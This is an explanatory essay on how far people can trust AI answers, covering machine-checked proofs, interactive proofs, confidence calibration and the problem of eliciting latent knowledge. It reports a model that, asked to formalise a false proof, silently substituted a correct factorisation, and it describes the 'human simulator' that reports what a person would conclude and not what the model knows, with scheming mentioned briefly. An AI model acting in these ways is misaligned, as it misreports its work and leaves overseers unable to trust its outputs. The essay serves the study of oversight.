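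The official problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. The versions without a force remain open, so a reader who takes the headline to be about an undisturbed fluid has misunderstood what was proved. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, is the best available judge of whether the result answers the question the institute meant to ask. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

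OpenAI also published a 166-page paper, and many readers would assume that the Lean code confirms it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, together with a false proof:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2 \ge 0$$

At *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

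The Lean code for Navier–Stokes also differs from the written proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, which is a weaker result but evidently enough to prove the final theorem. In a second case, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. Bastounis and colleagues think this happens because AI systems keep revising their code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards them for keeping the original reasoning.

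They accept that the theorem is correct but make no claim about whether the paper is. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So people have very good grounds to trust the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check it first.

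Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation in general is harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no method can work for every text. People can still compare a single paper with its code. The researchers did this themselves, and the work was slow even with an AI system pointing out discrepancies.

### Three hundred results with certificates

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model on 372 open problems. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised about 300 of the main results. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results. *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* (Tom's Hardware) adds that researchers found nonsensical explanations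 and work that others had already done.

The 300 checked results are right, but that does not show that the rest probably are too. The kernel accepts only valid proofs, so even a model that was wrong nine times out of ten could produce 300 accepted results in 3,000 attempts. To learn how accurate the model is, one has to know how many attempts failed and why the remaining results have no certificate.

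Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 372 problems has one main result, so that 72 lack a certificate, and that every formal statement is the intended one. The same 300 successes then fit very different stories:

- OpenAI picked 300 results at random, tried to formalise them and succeeded every time. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate among the other 72 is probably below about 1%.
- OpenAI tried to formalise all 372 and failed with 72. False results always fail, so they have collected in the remainder. If 335 of the 372 are right (90%), all 300 formalised ones are among them, which leaves 35 right out of 72, or 49%.

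Real failures could also come from subjects that Mathlib doesn't cover yet, which would make the remainder look worse than it is. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing its failed attempts or by having outsiders choose the next results to formalise. If a retracted result had a certificate, someone should check whether its formal statement was badly written. Retracted results without certificates are evidence about how often the model errs without a checker.

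Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by with the Yang–Mills problem. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the physicists first want to be convinced it is correct. At the end of October, anyone outside that committee who believed the claim was extrapolating from OpenAI's other results.

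### Believed but not understood

Few mathematicians doubt the certified theorems. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the community seems to agree that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, because the Lean code compiled. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong with the Riemann proof at about zero. Superinteressante quotes de Moura as saying people checked the Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that the remaining distrust is more about the ethics of AI companies.

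The complaints are mostly about how little people learn from these proofs. Gómez-Serrano also said that OpenAI's paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, and James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to get any understanding from it. Tao observes that these results lead to far fewer seminars and collaborations than traditional breakthroughs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Alpöge wrote that he was presenting his argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Buzzard has been relaxed about proofs that no single person understands, since papers with twenty authors can already be like that, but he has also said that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

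A machine-checked proof is reason enough to believe a theorem, and a reader's failure to follow the proof is no evidence against it. But a reader who understands the proof can often tell whether it would still work if the assumptions changed slightly, and can notice when the formal statement leaves out the interesting case. Without that understanding, the reader needs a new machine check for every new statement.

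### Convincing a weaker verifier

A certificate can be an exchange of questions and answers instead of a document that someone checks from beginning to end. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, choosing the questions partly at random.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. She repeats this 20 times. If the colours differ, he always knows, but if the balls are identical he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So if he gets all 20 right, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

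What protects her is a property called soundness. Whatever strategy the prover uses, the chance of getting a wrong answer past the verifier is at most some small number *s*:

$$P(\text{verifier accepts} \mid \text{the answer is wrong}) \le s \quad \text{for every prover}$$

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE. The theorem about debate covers the same class, but with two opponents instead of one prover. The prover may need enormous computing power, but the verifier doesn't.

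Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is right. Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 1,001 and 637 it is 91, and the model can prove this by supplying the numbers 2 and −3:

$$2 \times 1001 - 3 \times 637 = 91$$

The verifier checks that 91 divides both 1,001 and 637 and that the equation holds, without having to search for divisors. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, so it can't be larger than 91.

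A benchmark score is an average, so it does not guarantee that any particular answer is right. Soundness applies to each answer, including answers to unfamiliar questions. It also provides what the drug company lacked, a way to set a lower bound on accuracy without an answer key. If a model convinces a sound verifier on 90% of a set of questions, at least about 90% of its answers are right. The other 10% could be right or wrong, because a model may know an answer and fail to prove it.

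### Questions that have no certificate

Machine-checked proof works when the answer follows from written rules. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions engineers who verify chip designs this way and French researchers who used the method to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The law and a family's income determine the benefit, so a program can check the calculation, but not whether the family reported its income truthfully.

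Even with software, people can only prove the properties they thought to write down. Suppose someone proves that a compression program always restores the original file. A program that copies the file without making it smaller satisfies the same statement.

Most questions about the world depend on facts that no set of axioms contains. OpenAI's theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous, while water consists of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. The proof therefore shows where the equations stop describing water. Scientists established how well the equations describe water in other conditions by measuring real fluids.

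The drug company could in principle get a certificate that its system had analysed a trial correctly, or that a drug must work if a certain model of the disease is true. The certificate could not establish that the model is true, because that depends on patients' bodies. People have not yet agreed on a formal statement of what they mean by a claim such as "this AI system is not scheming", so a kernel would have nothing to check.

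## The model's own confidence and what it knows

Even when an answer has no certificate, the model that gave it may have some information about whether it is right, much as a student often knows which exam answers were guesses. We could therefore adopt the model's confidence as our own, and treat an answer it gives with 80% confidence as 80% likely to be right. Or we could make the weaker assumption that the model reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

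### Getting a number out of a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token it might write next. The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If these are 90%, 80% and 95%, the product is 68%. Long answers get low products whatever their quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 88%. Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the answer is to be true.

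The difference matters more for models that reason before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. By the time it writes the answer, it gives those words a probability close to 1, even if the answer is wrong.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence does.

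A model that states inaccurate confidence percentages may still have the information to give better ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examines activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and finds a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy along one direction and the stated confidence along another, almost at right angles to the first. Training can improve the connection between the two. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model mostly learned to express what it could already estimate.

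### Paying a model for its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract the Brier penalty. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model expects to earn most by stating *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p*². It therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state that answer's true chance. Other penalties can spoil this. The table gives the expected reward when the model states the true chance:

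| Chance that the answer is right | Reward for being right, minus Brier penalty | Brier penalty alone | Reward for being right, minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but with the logarithmic penalty, such an answer still scores better than one with an even chance of being right.

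### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on six other benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. For comparison, they trained a second model only to answer correctly. They used a separate classifier and a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the model's activations) to try to predict when the second model's answers were right.

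| Method | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same model, with a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The same model, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward gave the best calibration in both columns and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. But the calibration only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points on average. The same reward applied to mathematics problems gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. The unfamiliar questions all had answer keys, so they may well be more like the training questions than uncheckable questions are.

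A test that needs no answer key would have revealed some of this overconfidence. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Only one of them can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were higher on other benchmarks. The drug company could run the same test on answers it has not checked. A total above 100% would reveal overconfidence, but as with other consistency tests, passing would be little evidence that the model's confidence was justified.

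Researchers can also test a model's confidence with questions that nobody could know the answer to. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes some among its 200 private multiple-choice questions. If nothing favours any of four options, the right confidence is 25%, and a researcher knows this without an answer key. A model that states 90% fails the test, but one that states 25% may have learned only to recognise unanswerable questions and could still be overconfident about difficult but answerable ones.

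### A model's odds on 87 open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model's confidence on unsolved problems. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 of the conjectures, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated.

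| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied about 54 successes, but there were nine. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by saying 50% every time. The model was better at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who tried only the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher would have got four of the nine solutions. With so few successes, the ranking could be much better or worse in a second batch.

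The model probably looked more overconfident than it would have on an ordinary list, because it chose the problems with its highest estimates, and those tend to be overestimates. It was also predicting, before it started, whether it would find a proof, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. Still, these were real open questions, and the stated percentages were far too high.

Khaitan and colleagues could find this out because Lean checked the solutions, although some certificates assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express. A user who knew the results could read "80%" as roughly 40% next time. For questions without certificates, nobody would know what correction to apply.

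Users who are not told about such errors tend to follow the stated confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. On puzzles where right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. Where the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2. The accurate labels separated right advice from wrong perfectly, which calibration does not guarantee, because answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are still wrong one time in five.

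### A measure that needs no answers when people use it

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, propose a measure for cases where correct answers are missing. They call the model under assessment the student and compare it with an expert, usually a much larger model:

1. Student and expert answer the same questions. Each of the student's tokens counts as correct if the expert has the same token in the same position.
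2. For each common token, a program called a calibrator learns to estimate from the student's activations how likely such a match is.
3. The researchers combine these estimates with ordinary confidence measures into 15 indicators for each answer.
4. A classifier learns from answers marked right or wrong how to turn the indicators into a verdict.

Once the classifier is trained, the measure needs only the student's answer and internal numbers. But building it relied on a check twice, first in using the expert's answers as a reference and then in training the classifier on marked answers.

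The researchers tested the classifier on programs in BF, a language with eight commands, and on mathematics problems and medical questions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the classifier identifies and the share of wrong answers it identifies. Guessing would score 50%.

| Domain | Source of the reference | Source of the marks | Ordinary measures alone | With the new indicators |
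|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF programs | Compiler | Running the program | 62% | 83% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 64% | 64% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 72% |
| Medicine (four students) | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | 70–86% | 70–86% |

The new indicators added less than one point in mathematics and medicine. They added 21 points on BF, but only one or two in a separate comparison with statistical tests, because the ordinary measures alone already reached 78% to 79% there. Each figure in the table comes from the best of many combinations of indicators. The full set offers more combinations to choose from, which could by itself explain gains of a fraction of a point.

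A more basic problem is that the marks in mathematics depend on which AI judge gives them. Of the same 6,845 answers, one judge accepted 94% and the other 50%. A user's trust could not match both rates, and the classifier can only learn to predict the marks of the judge it was trained on.

The reference has weaknesses. Suppose the expert writes "The answer is 12" and the student writes "So the answer is 12". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so none of the student's tokens count as correct. Ermilova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to say which single token is right. They say they measure how typical an answer is and do not treat the expert as an oracle.

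The researchers checked whether the classifiers transfer by training them on each of seven sets of marked answers and testing them on all seven. Replacing one ordinary indicator with a new one helped in 25 of the 49 combinations. Where it hurt, it lowered the AUROC by at most 0.036. Classifiers that used more of the new indicators transferred less well. In any case, a new domain requires a new calibrator, and therefore a new expert.

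The linking assumption is that answers typical of the expert tend to be right, and that the marks behind the classifier apply to the new questions. A company could reasonably use the measure to decide which of a small model's answers to send to a larger one. The measure is much less useful for the most capable system available, because there is no larger model to serve as the expert, and because the calibrator treats it as a warning sign when the system gets something right that the expert would have got wrong.

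### A model that answers as a person would

All these methods train a model, or a program that reads it, to predict a grader's verdict. If the grader is always right, this is the same as predicting the truth. Otherwise, a confidence of 90% might mean a 90% chance that the answer is true or a 90% chance that a person would accept it.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this difficulty in 2021 and called it the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their example, partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts what cameras will show if people carry out a given plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever happens. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict the picture, so it has that information in some form, and the problem is to train it to report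 it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out the two ways of answering that such training could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence the person can see. Asked whether the people are safe, they would answer as follows:

| What happened | What the person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
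|---|---|---|---|
| People are safe, cameras work | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| People are hurt, cameras work | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| People are hurt, and an inspector finds the tampering | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| People are hurt, and nobody finds the tampering | Safe | **Not safe** | **Safe** |

People can provide correct labels only for the first three rows. Both ways of answering earn the same reward on those rows, so no number of additional examples from them would train the model to prefer one way over the other. Better inspectors would move some cases from the last row to the third, but the human simulator would then predict what those inspectors conclude.

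*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about whether training on human marks produces a model that reports what it knows. If people mark 1,000 answers and make 20 predictable mistakes, a model that knows the truth and reports it earns 980 points, while one that predicts the marks earns all 1,000. Training that produces the highest-scoring model therefore produces the one that predicts the marks. If the markers make no mistakes in training but would make some later, both models earn 1,000 points, and a method that chooses only by score may produce either.

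The second result shows that training can go wrong, not that it usually does. It also applies only to methods that don't favor one equally successful model over another. Developers might still get a direct translator if it is easier for a network to learn, or if they can look inside the model and check whether they have one.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Looking inside is a route to what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. Researchers usually try it with a linear probe.

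In 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a way to find one without labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. The probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and the search looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

$$\bigl(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\bigr)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first part is small if the two probabilities add up to 100%, and the second is small if one of them is close to zero. Probabilities that matched the truth would meet both conditions, because exactly one of the two statements is true.

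Sebastian Farquhar and other researchers objected in 2023 that other features also behave this way. For example, "most people would agree with this" may also hold for exactly one statement in each pair. A probe for that feature would satisfy the search perfectly, but it would be the human simulator again. The search also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", because swapping the ends doesn't change the quantity being minimized. Researchers need known answers to identify the feature they have found, and those answers can distinguish truth from popular opinion only where the two differ.

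Later probes mostly learn from statements labelled true or false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise reasonably well from limited labels, but describes the main challenge as finding patterns that hold where people cannot verify the answers. In the study by Damani and colleagues, a linear probe was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even on the benchmark it was trained on (AUROC 0.55). Ermilova and colleagues' probe of one medical model did better, with a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, almost as good as the 73.2% from their best combination of indicators.

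*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The paper compares the truth probe with one that separates falsehoods people once believed from other falsehoods, and finds that the two point in almost perpendicular directions. This is some evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply detect what people find believable, at least for mistakes that people have since corrected, since a mistake that everyone still makes would be labelled "true".

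Checking a probe against known answers is a poor test of whether it reads beliefs, because a model can believe something false. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses to that case, then measures how well a single stated probability can replace those responses. For the best models, that probability recovers more than 90% of the predictive performance, while weaker models' reports fit their other behaviour less well. This comparison can show, without anyone knowing the truth, whether a model's reports fit its other behaviour. However, a model could also pass if it consistently spoke and acted as a mistaken person would.

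### Planting a belief

Researchers can get around this by giving a model a belief themselves. They build models with hidden knowledge to test elicitation methods, and Friedl and colleagues hope to see more experiments with such models.

Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of invented documents in which a made-up compound damages the liver. They show the model and a person the same reassuring summary of the compound and ask whether it is safe. The person, who has never seen the documents, says yes. The model says no if it reports its own belief, but yes if it is a human simulator, which gives the answer it expects from the person. The researchers know that the honest answer is no, even though the compound doesn't exist and neither answer can be factually correct.

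Unlike the marked questions, this test separates the model's belief from the person's. The researchers would first have to confirm that the model had adopted the belief, perhaps by seeing whether it avoids the compound when it designs a treatment. They would also have to keep the test out of training, or the model could learn to predict what researchers who plant beliefs want to hear.

The linking assumption is that a model that is honest about planted beliefs is also honest about beliefs it acquired in other ways. But planted beliefs may be easier to report, since they are simple and people can put them into words. Researchers can partly test the assumption by planting different kinds of beliefs and predicting which ones the model will report.

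### Honest and wrong

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. Honesty is the easier standard to meet, because any system with beliefs could report them, even though no system can know everything.

How much an honest report is worth depends on what the model knows. Suppose a model's belief about a yes-or-no question is right with probability *k*, and its answer matches its belief with probability *h*, independently of whether the belief is right. Then the answer is right with probability:

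$$hk + (1-h)(1-k)$$

| Beliefs that are right | Answers right if 90% match the belief | Answers right if all match the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |

Perfect honesty adds nothing if the model knows nothing, and nine points if its beliefs are right 95% of the time, so honesty matters more as systems become more capable. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest. But we can apply that result to a particular question only if we know the system is capable enough to answer it, which is again a claim about its accuracy.

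Honesty is most useful when the system has good information that people lack, such as whether it ran the tests it claims to have run or whether it is pursuing a hidden goal. If the model honestly gives the drug company a forecast of 60%, the company learns what the model thinks but still has to decide how much the model knows about biology.

Even an honest report requires some shared concepts. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if a question referred to nothing in the system's picture of the world. Christiano argues in the abstract of a talk, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that succeeding in the easy cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model knows and have words for it, would already help a great deal. The camera is an easy case, because people understand what tampering means.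 A proof step that uses ideas no mathematician has may not be an easy case, and an honest model might have no way to tell us what it believes about that step.
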